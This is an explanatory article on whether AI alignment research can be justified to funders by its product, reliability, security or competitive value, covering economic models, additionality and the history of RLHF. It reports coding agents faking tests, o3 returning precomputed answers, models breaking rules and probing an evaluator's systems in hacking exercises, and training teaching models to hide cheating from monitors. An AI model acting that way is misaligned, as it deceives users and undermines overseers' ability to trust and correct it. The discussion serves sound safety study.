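# Justifying AI alignment research by product quality, reliability or capability in order to fund it

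## What it means to fund alignment research for its product value

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are hard to supervise. The field grew out of concern that more capable future systems might pursue something else and do great harm. Companies, investors and governments pay for much of the work, and most of them want nearer-term benefits, such as a better product, an agent that finishes its job, protection from attack, or a lead over a rival. A researcher who uses those benefits to justify alignment work to a funder is using a commercial framing.

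### One project and three reasons to pay for it

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects software with little human help. Coding agents produce more code than anyone can read, so developers rely on automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the software returns the right answers. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to pass them without building the software. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the intended task.

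Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found an extreme case when they asked agents to build whole programs from a written specification. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler", supposedly a program that translates source code into runnable form, which in fact kept the test inputs in a lookup table. To measure the habit over 30 such tasks, they gave the agents one set of tests to work against and kept another set hidden. The visible tests check features one at a time (in a database, joining tables or grouping rows). The hidden tests combine those features, as the specification already demands. The measure is a subtraction:

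gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, still showed gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Across all runs, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program length. However, the gap doesn't distinguish an agent that honestly tried and failed to make its features work together from one that memorised the answers.

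Suppose an AI company could pay a team to train its coding model not to fake passing tests. A safety researcher would base the case for this project on METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, caught OpenAI's o3 model returning an answer that the scoring program had already computed. When asked whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats METR's figures for one task: o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer likely intended. METR made 20 attempts per prompt, so the rise is a difference of three attempts and means little. The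 researcher values the project because it is a small, checkable instance of a general problem, in which a system can identify what people want but does something else. The training method also matters, because METR warns that punishing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

A product manager doesn't need this theory to see the problem when a customer pays for working software and gets a fake. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's launch announcement for the model of that name, presents honesty as one of the model's most prominent improvements and reports that it is around four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The figure comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. Customers would notice a fall from 40% to 10%, but the ratio also fits a fall from 0.4%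 to 0.1%, which they would not notice.

A security official worries about shortcuts because an agent that breaks rules to reach its goal is a hazard inside a government network, even if it writes good code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. The institute set models hacking exercises with fixed limits, and every model it checked tried to break them some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

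The product manager, the official and the researcher would all approve the budget, but they would stop funding the work at different points. The product manager would stop once customers no longer complain, and the official would stop once the agent stays within its authorised limits. The researcher would still need to find out whether the model had stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

### Alignment, capability, reliability, security and the alignment tax

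Capability is what an AI system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. It is useful to distinguish this from alignment, which concerns what the system is trying to do. If alignment meant only giving users what they want, a chess program that won more games would be better aligned, since its programmer wants wins, and designing a faster chip would count as alignment research. When o3 returned the stored answer, it manipulated the test environment with some skill, but it was trying to raise its score instead of doing the task. A less capable model that attempted the real problem, failed and said so would be better aligned.

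Reliability is another separate property. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow its definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They break it into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (the system's confidence matches its success) and safety (meaning only that failures have limited consequences). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory.

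The consistency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues shows why equally capable agents can differ in reliability. They run each task many times, take the success rate p on that task, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time overall. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so p is 1 or 0 on every task and the agent scores a perfect 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so p is always 0.5 and it scores 0. The two agents are equally accurate, but a business could build a process around the first and would struggle to use the second. When they tested 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

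Under the same formula, a reliable system can serve a bad goal. An agent that hard-codes the test answers on every run, and passes every time, gets a perfect score for consistency. The other dimensions would reveal the cheating only if someone had listed it as a violation or tested the software on new inputs. Rabanser and colleagues expressly exclude value alignment and deliberate attacks from their scope.

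Security is the ability to withstand someone who wants the system to fail or to work for them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an agent will read while working. An agent may be dependable in ordinary use and still obey the hidden text. Security and alignment overlap in cases like the British one, where the model itself attempted the intrusion and no outside attacker took part.

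The alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, separates these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He converts lost performance into computing cost: if the aligned model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100%. Development costs include researchers and the people who rate answers, and he guesses that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20% of what it cost to develop GPT-3, the model it was built on. The third cost is delay, as alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers cheaply.

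An honest coding agent can lose buyers because of this tax. If it reports that two tests still fail while a rival's agent reports success, a buyer who compares only the visible scores will prefer the rival. A commercial framing works best where the buyer can see the difference, or where the tax is negative, meaning that the alignment method also improves performance and developers gain by adopting it.

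### Four justifications and the people who hear them

The product-quality argument is aimed at developers, in particular the managers who decide what a company's research teams work on. They fund research that improves model behaviour in ways customers notice, such as making fewer false claims of success and following instructions as they were meant. They have little reason to fund research into why the behaviour improved, which is often what safety researchers most want to know.

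Reliability also matters to business customers, and through them to investors. Investors pay for expected revenue, and an agent that fails one time in ten without warning is hard to sell for payroll or medical records. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. But a survey of concerns doesn't show what people will buy, and there is even less evidence about what investors reward. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* reports the honesty claim alongside a $65 billion funding round. Anthropic was plainly willing to promote the model's honesty at the time, but the article doesn't link the investors' decision to it.

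Governments respond to arguments about security. They pay partly for protection and partly for measurement, since an official deciding whether a ministry may use an agent needs test results they can trust. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, searched the centre's past test records for agents that had cheated successfully. On two public benchmarks, one of coding and one of hacking, they found cheating in 0.1 to 0.3% of records, depending on the type. On an internal benchmark where agents had to exploit a particular software flaw, agents instead crashed the server by flooding it in 4.8% of records. These rates are lower bounds, but they are small, and the argument for funding depends less on the average rate than on the damage one undetected case could do.

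The capability, or competitiveness, argument is that alignment research helps a company or country get ahead. It is aimed at executives, investors, and governments that fear a foreign rival. Of the four justifications, it is the most persuasive to people who are indifferent to safety, and the most hazardous. Alignment research sometimes speeds up AI progress in general, which is called capability spillover. Under the other justifications, spillover is a side effect that a careful researcher can try to limit, but under this one the funder is paying for it.

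Unlike these buyers, a foundation concerned with long-term risk is paying to reduce that risk, and it takes the commercial case as a sign that companies will adopt the results. The commercial case should also make it question additionality, the part of a result that would not have come about without its money. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, puts at about 70% the chance that the overselling and cheating its author sees in current agents will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. The author doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the same faults in work that experts find hard to check. If that is right, a donor's grant to stop coding agents faking tests mostly funds work the company would have funded anyway. METR's evidence points somewhat the other way, because developers already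 had a reason to fix reward hacking in 2025 and several of them were still shipping models that did it.

### What candour requires

Three different practices go under the name of commercial framing, and they ask different things of the researcher.

The mildest way to justify alignment research by its product value is to mention a real side benefit. For example, a team chooses the test-faking project because it wants to understand how models learn to deceive, and tells the company that the work should also reduce customer complaints. This isn't dishonest, but to be candid the team must also say what the project is mainly for, give evidence for the size of the benefit, and identify which parts of the budget won't improve the product. A funder who knows this can still agree to fund the work, and has less reason to cancel it when a quarter passes without a better product.

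Choosing projects for their side benefit goes further, because the funder's interest then decides what gets studied. The team drops a study of tasks that experts cannot easily check and studies test-faking instead, where progress shows within months. The company gets what it pays for, but donors, colleagues and the public may be misled if they take a busy research programme as a sign that someone is working on the hard problem. To be candid with them, the team has to disclose how it chose its projects and what it left undone. Redwood Research advises safety researchers to concentrate on the cases that are very hard to check and to leave everyday faults in software engineering to the companies, whose commercial success that work would advance.

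Relabelling unrelated work is deception, whether a team sells a company abstract theory as a reliability project or sells a donor ordinary product development as alignment. The latter is a form of safetywashing, the presentation of general capability gains as progress in safety, and it can happen without anyone telling a literal lie. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models tend to show smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. A company could therefore train a generally better coder, watch the gap shrink, and announce a success against reward hacking without having done any alignment research. AISI counted attempts to break the rules instead, and found no such link to capability. A team that wants credit for alignment should compare models of equal capability, with and without its method, and report rule-breaking attempts as well as the gap between tests. If the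 benefit disappears in that comparison, the team should drop the alignment label, because disclosure would not make it accurate.

### Why the time horizon matters

How much this matters depends partly on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as industrialisation did. If it is three years away, a research programme needs only three years of funding, and the direction of the work matters far more than how long its funders would keep paying. If it is decades away, funding has to last through several recessions, changes of government, and any policy lull, when governments lose interest in AI safety as a reason to spend or regulate.

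The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, about one every six years, so a 25-year programme should expect around four. If it has one funder, and we assume for illustration that the funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing in each recession, the programme has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving all four. With a second funder that has the same odds of withdrawing but unrelated reasons for paying, the chance that both withdraw in the same recession is only 4%, and the programme's chance of survival rises to about 85% (0.96⁴). This assumes that the programme replaces any funder it loses before the next recession.

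The best argument for a commercial framing is that it protects alignment research by adding a funder whose reasons for paying are unrelated to those of other funders. Its weakness is that the same shock can affect them all. A recession, for example, cuts company revenue, tax receipts and the value of foundations' endowments at the same time. A commercial funder adds protection only if it still has a reason to pay after a shock that drives the others away.

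Research funded for one purpose has gone on to serve others. During the Cold War, the US Navy paid for part of the early science of global warming because it wanted to understand the oceans and air in which it operated. Funding of that kind has to be renewed, and at each renewal the funder can compare what the researchers promised with what they delivered. A relabelled project might win funding once on its title, but over 25 years it would have to keep winning renewals from people who had seen its results.

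## Which alignment research a paying customer would support

A company deciding whether to renew a research budget compares the cost of the research with what the company gained from it. Economists call this gain the private return. The social return also counts the gains and losses of everyone outside the company. A profit-seeking company increases its research spending until one more dollar brings in only one more dollar of private return, then stops, even if the next dollar would save other people ten dollars.

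Suppose a project to stop a coding agent faking its tests costs $1 million and would save the developer $1.5 million in refunds and lost contracts. The developer pays for it. A study of whether the same agent behaves differently when it detects no monitoring also costs $1 million. It would save the developer $300,000 and save $5 million for other firms whose systems the agent might damage. The developer turns it down, although society would have gained a net $4.3 million.

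### Losses that fall on outsiders

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), companies have the least reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If a million people each lose a few dollars, few of them will sue, and if the damage appears ten years later, the managers who cut the safety budget have probably moved on. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. The incentive is weaker still for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and the rest of the damage would fall on other people whatever the courts decided.

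A company's research can also benefit its rivals. If a developer publishes a training method that makes agents more honest, rivals can use it without having paid for the failed experiments that led to it. The developer might keep the method secret to protect its return, but then other companies' agents would not benefit from it.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer wants a résumé-screening program to be free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools and still makes biased decisions.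 Direct alignment fails here because the developer didn't get what he wanted. In another example, a social network's recommendation system maximises the time people spend on it and increases political polarisation, and its developer leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what its operator wanted at other people's expense.

Korinek and Balwit give two versions of the recommendation system example. The system has the same effects in both, but it is a failure of direct alignment when the developer is dismayed by the polarisation. A company in that position will pay for a fix because its product doesn't do what it wants. No alignment researcher can sell a fix to a developer who doesn't mind the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit expect social alignment to be an afterthought for many developers, and they look to outside pressure such as laws, taxes, subsidies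 and professional norms. A tax on a harm raises the private return on research that prevents it.

Companies don't pay for all the direct alignment that society needs. When an agent disobeys its operator and damages a stranger's computers, direct alignment has failed, but the stranger bears much of the loss, and the operator will pay to prevent only its own share. Most long-term alignment research concerns failures like this, in which the developer also wants the system to behave but has far less at stake than everyone else combined.

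### What a market for safety would buy

Companies pay for some safety even when no law requires it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, Tsoy derives how much. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it, but the provider loses nothing directly.

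The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over an access fee. After that, each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies decide how much to sell. Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last move. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / N^β, with N = k + n^ρ

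Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. N is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the agency's own data k and the provider's data n. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data fits any one agency's work less well than the agency's own data does.

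An agency buys data until the next item would save it no more than the item costs. This gives it a target for N:

target = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an item of data and A is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its own costs. The agency buys only the difference between this target and what the provider has already supplied.

Competition makes A larger, because an agency with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but its rivals have lost them. As a result, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the combined profit of the whole industry. Tsoy also compares their spending with market welfare, which adds consumers' benefit from what they buy to industry profit. Lower costs mean lower prices, so this benchmark calls for more safety. The agencies exceed it only if

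γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their products are. Two agencies can never satisfy this condition, and five satisfy it only when γ is above about 0.59. Setting β = 1 in Tsoy's formulas shows how much the benchmark matters. With five agencies and γ = 0.8, their target is about 91% above the level that maximises industry profit, but only 9% above the level that maximises market welfare. With γ = 0.3, it is about 10% below the welfare level.

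Each new agency reduces the others' sales, so they gain less from lower costs, and the target falls as the number of agencies, m, rises. More competitors therefore don't necessarily make a product safer.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it benefits only through its fees. A safer model saves the agencies money, and bargaining gives the provider a share φ of that saving. Suppose the agencies pay a flat subscription and would still add some data of their own even if the provider supplied the efficient amount. The provider's data, counting the safety the model starts with, is then φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the efficient amount, or a quarter if φ and ρ are both 0.5. The agencies would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each bargains over its own fee, so nobody arranges the payment. Underspending is less certain if the provider supplies so much data that the agencies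 add none. Its partial share of the savings still holds its spending down, but rivalry between the agencies pushes spending up by making each willing to pay more for a safer model.

If a regulator audits the provider and demands more safety training, the agencies buy less data themselves. As long as they still buy some, the two changes cancel exactly and the finished chatbot is no safer. It becomes safer only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds the agencies' target. The rule can still raise profits and market welfare, because the provider does work once that each agency would otherwise repeat.

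A minimum standard for the finished chatbot raises safety if the regulator sets it above that target. If the standard is too strict, agencies may give up the model, and an overly strict audit may drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines increase b and therefore the target, but they reduce profits. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider does not improve safety, because the provider recovers the cost through its fees.

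Tsoy derives these results without data from real firms, assuming identical agencies, small accident costs, perfect enforcement and a model that can't help one agency drive out the rest. The paper defines safety as properties that improve smoothly with more training data, without making the model less useful. It excludes catastrophic risk, and its measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Even counting that harm doesn't always justify more safety spending, because a safer model lowers costs and raises sales, which creates more occasions for accidents. The finding of overinvestment therefore applies to agencies training a chatbot not to insult or misadvise customers. It isn't evidence that companies spend too much on finding out whether a model conceals its aims, since that research might produce an explanation or a new method instead of a larger dataset.

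### When the agent has aims of its own

Tsoy's chatbots have accidents, but they don't pursue anything against their owners' wishes. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper from November 2026, models agents that do. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent maximises

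(expected share of profit that survives a common loss × profit) + proxy score

The proxy score is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, and the agent's owner does not value that reward. A common loss is an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output, and it becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity. Pinter cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of how one firm's agents can harm others.

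Prices somewhat discourage diversion. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI becomes more profitable. In Pinter's main example, halving the useful capacity raises the return on the next unit by about 74%, so each further unit an agent diverts gives up more profit. But a common loss would reduce profits without reducing the proxy score. If agents expect a lot of diversion, and therefore a likely loss, useful work is worth less to them and they divert more. In the same example, the economy could settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable.

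A firm deciding how much AI capacity to buy treats wages and the common risk as outside its control. Pinter finds that firms therefore buy too much in an economy with one sector. In a numerical example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. With two sectors, device makers can instead buy too little. If they add AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce and expensive. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for agents at software firms, and total diversion can fall.

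In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make faking less rewarding. This is close to what a company buys when it funds work on reward hacking. Firms don't always buy too little of it. When every firm verifies more, production grows, wages rise and each firm earns less from verification than it expected. People would be slightly better off with less verification if there were no common risk, and if there is one, extra verification could help or harm overall. But when firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, agents divert less, the common risk falls and useful output stays about the same. In the one-sector model, a company therefore spends too much on computing power relative to better control of its agents.

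The feedback from risk to diversion depends on the assumption that a common loss doesn't affect the proxy score. If the loss reduced the score and profits equally, the feedback would disappear, although firms would still ignore the risk they impose on others. Pinter also fixes the supply of labour and assumes that owners know what their agents want but cannot control how those agents use capacity. The claim that firms buy too much capacity holds only if the feedback is too weak to make diversion self-reinforcing.

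To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked each of four language models three times for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures rest on guesses by AI models, so the paper is better evidence about the direction of the incentives than about their size.

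### How much safety comes with product value

The two papers concern how much companies invest in safety, but companies also choose which research projects to fund. A simple selection model illustrates how that choice could affect long-term safety. The model does not come from a published study.

Give every possible alignment project a product value v and a long-term safety value s, and measure both in standard deviations above or below the average project. Let r be the correlation between them. Suppose that all projects cost the same, that v and s follow a joint bell curve, and that a company funds the top 10% of projects by v. On a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The funded projects' average safety value is therefore

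mean s = 1.755 × r

At r = 0.3, this is 0.53 standard deviations above the average project. At r = 0 it is zero, so the company does no better for safety than if it had chosen projects at random. A funder who could see s and chose projects by it would get 1.755.

A modest correlation also leaves most of the best safety projects without money. At r = 0.3, the company would fund about 22% of the projects in the top tenth for safety, compared with 10% if it chose at random.

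The correlation is high if the faults that annoy customers today have the same causes as the faults that would be dangerous later. Test-faking is a good candidate. If a model fakes tests because training rewards it for looking successful, a method that removes this tendency might also work on a more capable model that could fake more serious things. The correlation is low if dangerous behaviour appears only in systems that can outwit their supervisors, since no customer has yet met the problem. It is also low if the harm falls on people other than the customer. Much of the disagreement about commercial funding is over whether dangerous systems will be scaled-up versions of current agents, which would put r well above zero, or will fail in new ways, which would put it close to zero. Nobody can settle this by measurement yet, because s depends on how systems that don't exist will behave.

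The correlation could even be negative. Customers may be content with a system that appears to do a good job and passes every audit they know how to run. A company can satisfy them by training the system to produce work that looks right, which makes the remaining faults harder to find.

A donor can learn little from a high product value alone. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is an example. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that alignment research has come to favour interpretability and obedience because AI companies can use them. Researchers who can see inside a model may find deception, but they may also find inefficiencies whose removal makes the model more powerful. Interpretability would then rank high on v, while its s would depend on which of these uses mattered more. The post offers a suspicion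 about motives but no evidence about which use matters more.

The selection model also takes the list of projects as given, whereas researchers who know what a funder likes may propose different ones.

### Whether the work would happen anyway

Even if r is high, additionality is still a problem. On one view, donors should leave profitable research to companies and pay for what companies won't.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, an online essay, describes a view that it considers fairly common among alignment researchers, that AI companies would in any case align models on tasks people can check, because they need to do so to get useful work out of them. One commenter on the essay agrees and already discounts the value of alignment work for that reason. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum post, argues that companies are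 unlikely to do highly theoretical safety research, so a donor who funds it adds to the total amount done, while experimental work has a smaller additional effect.

The argument is easiest to assess with numbers. Let p be the chance that someone else would do the project anyway. The expected value that a donor adds is

added value = safety value × (1 − p)

Suppose a project on test-faking has a safety value of 10 and a 90% chance of happening without the donor. Funding it adds an expected 10 × 0.1 = 1. A theoretical project with a safety value of 4 and a 10% chance of happening anyway adds 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the two cost the same, the donor should choose the theoretical project, even though its safety value is lower.

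This ranking is sensitive to p. If the chance that a company would do the test-faking project were 64% instead of 90%, the two projects would rank equally, and below 64% the donor should prefer test-faking. Nobody can estimate such a chance very precisely. Looking at what companies fund now doesn't help much either. As a commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* explains, the claim that others will do the work is about the future, so industry may still take up a project that nobody funds today.

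Tsoy's model suggests another way a grant can add nothing. If a donor pays the provider for extra safety training while the travel agencies are still buying their own, the agencies cut their spending until the chatbot is exactly as safe as before, so the donor has just paid part of their bill. This would not apply to research that companies never intended to buy.

One reply to the additionality objection is that doing work earlier has value even if someone would have done it eventually. Let e be the share of a project's value that would be lost by waiting for others to do it. The donor's added value becomes

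safety value × [(1 − p) + p × e]

The test-faking project now adds 1 + 9e, and the theoretical project adds 3.6 + 0.4e, so the test-faking project adds more once e exceeds about 0.3. An e that large is plausible if companies would take two years to reach the problem and would give agents a great deal of authority in the meantime, but not if they would reach it within months. Early work can also cause early harm if it speeds up AI development. Both the benefit and the harm of early work matter in the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, because companies might have developed it anyway.

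Who does the work may matter as well as when. A company under pressure to ship might punish every fake that its monitor catches, despite METR's warning that this can teach the agent to hide its cheating. A safety team might keep some monitors out of training, use them to check whether the agent had really changed, and publish the results. Both teams could claim to have fixed reward hacking, so p should measure the chance that somebody would have done the more careful version.

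Another reply is that the additionality objection depends on whose money is being spent. A donor who spends $1 million on test-faking research can't spend it on theory, and so gives up 3.6 units of safety to gain 1. A researcher inside a company may be able to move $1 million to test-faking research from a redesign of the billing page. The gain is still only 1 unit, but no theory research is lost, because the company was never going to fund it. Donors therefore have a good reason to leave commercially valuable work to companies, but the objection is a poor reason for employees to stop asking their companies to pay for that work.

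The employee's case is weaker if the company's safety budget is fixed, because the money then comes from another safety project instead of the billing page. It is also weaker if skilled researchers are scarcer than money, because a researcher who could have done the theoretical project but spends two years on test-faking gives up the same 3.6 units as the donor, even though the company pays the salary.

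## Preference training: an alignment method that improved products

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, as a step towards controlling systems whose goals are too complicated to write down. Five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and AI companies now pay for this kind of training as an ordinary part of making a product. People who think alignment research can pay for itself often cite RLHF. Critics who think such research speeds up AI development often cite it too, because ChatGPT drew a lot of money into the field.

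### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this training, it continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the continuation is useful. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a version of Llama with further training, answered in a full sentence and added that Bush served two terms.

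Developers usually begin this further training by paying people to write good answers and training the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF comes next. Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether its program passes the tests, and two tests still fail. The model writes two answers. Answer A reports the failures, and answer B claims that all the tests pass. A paid rater who can see the test results marks A as better. The developers collect thousands of comparisons like this one.

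They use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater will choose. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the rater prefers answer A over answer B. If the reward model starts by scoring A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, the difference is −0.5, so it predicts a 38% chance that the rater picks A, and the loss is 0.97. After training, it might score A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, which raises the predicted chance to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31.

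Finally, the developers train the language model to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose the starting model gives answer A, the honest one, 20% of the time and B 80%, so the odds of A are 0.25. The best trained model multiplies those odds by e^(score difference/β). With a difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the new odds are 1.85, and the model gives answer A 65% of the time. Its average reward is 1.15 and its penalty is 0.24, for a total of 0.91. The untrained model's total is 0.700. A model that always gave answer A would total 0.695, because the penalty would slightly exceed the gain in reward. If β were 0.1, the best model would give answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

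Developers need the penalty because the reward model only estimates what people like. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied the strength of the penalty. Raters liked the summaries better than before when the penalty was moderate. A very weak penalty led to reward hacking, in which the models exploited the reward model rather than a test suite. The reward model's scores kept rising while the raters' opinion of the summaries fell, until higher scores meant worse summaries.

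### From simulated robots to language

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested whether people could supply enough feedback to train an AI system. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from robot simulations and Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. With about 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on a programmed score. Results on the Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. They also used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill for which they had no programmed score.

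A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, cites this example to support a general worry that preference training rewards whatever a rater finds convincing.

Paul Christiano explained why he worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected the simple method to run into trouble because people can't easily judge the consequences of what a capable system does. He hoped to fix this with techniques in which AI systems help people judge, but those techniques also learn from expensive human feedback. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such feedback was impractical, so they weren't interested in the problems it might cause later. He worked on RLHF to make those problems worth studying.

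The same motive led OpenAI's safety researchers to language models, and it may have led them to build bigger ones. Dario Amodei, who led that research and now heads Anthropic, said in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values, according to an account quoted in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*. In a later conversation with Anthropic's other founders, he called RLHF "the whole reason" for scaling the models up. Chris Olah, another founder, said a second reason was that forecasting AI progress would help people take safety seriously. If these recollections by people who now run an AI company are accurate, the spillover from this research may have come much more from the larger models that safety researchers wanted to align than from the method of aligning them.

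The summarisation study already suggested that the method had commercial value. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) learned from raters' preferences. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. According to Christiano, the result looked ready for production, and some of his team began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

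### Cotra's case for commercially useful alignment work

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She used "narrowly superhuman" to describe a model that could outdo at least some people at a particular task if someone could get it to use what it had learned. GPT-3 had been trained on more medical writing than most of its users would ever read, but it had learned to continue text, so it might imitate a confused patient as readily as a doctor.

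Cotra proposed experiments, which she called sandwiching, on tasks where a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. Researchers train the model with help from only the less expert group, then ask the experts to evaluate the results. This lets researchers practice for a future in which people have to supervise a system that no expert can check.

The essay openly discussed the commercial value of such work, including the objection that it looked suspiciously close to maximising profit. But a project designed for profit would differ from one designed for safety research. A company that wants a medical chatbot will pay doctors to rate its answers, since that is the quickest way to a good product. A sandwiching experiment must exclude doctors during training, which makes the product harder to build but teaches researchers something about supervision. A company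 would fund the chatbot, but it has little reason to accept the restriction that makes the project useful for long-term safety.

Cotra also considered whether the work she proposed would speed up AI capabilities. She put total spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, about a hundred times the spending on that kind of work, and she expected the total to grow faster. On those figures, any acceleration from alignment researchers would be small. One objection is that most of the money goes to work far from the frontier, while these alignment researchers would work close to it. A commenter who favoured the proposal answered that research aimed at alignment should on average advance capability less than research aimed at capability, because otherwise companies would be making a mistake by not already doing the alignment research. This is sensible as a general expectation, but it assumes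 that companies know which research will advance capability most.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

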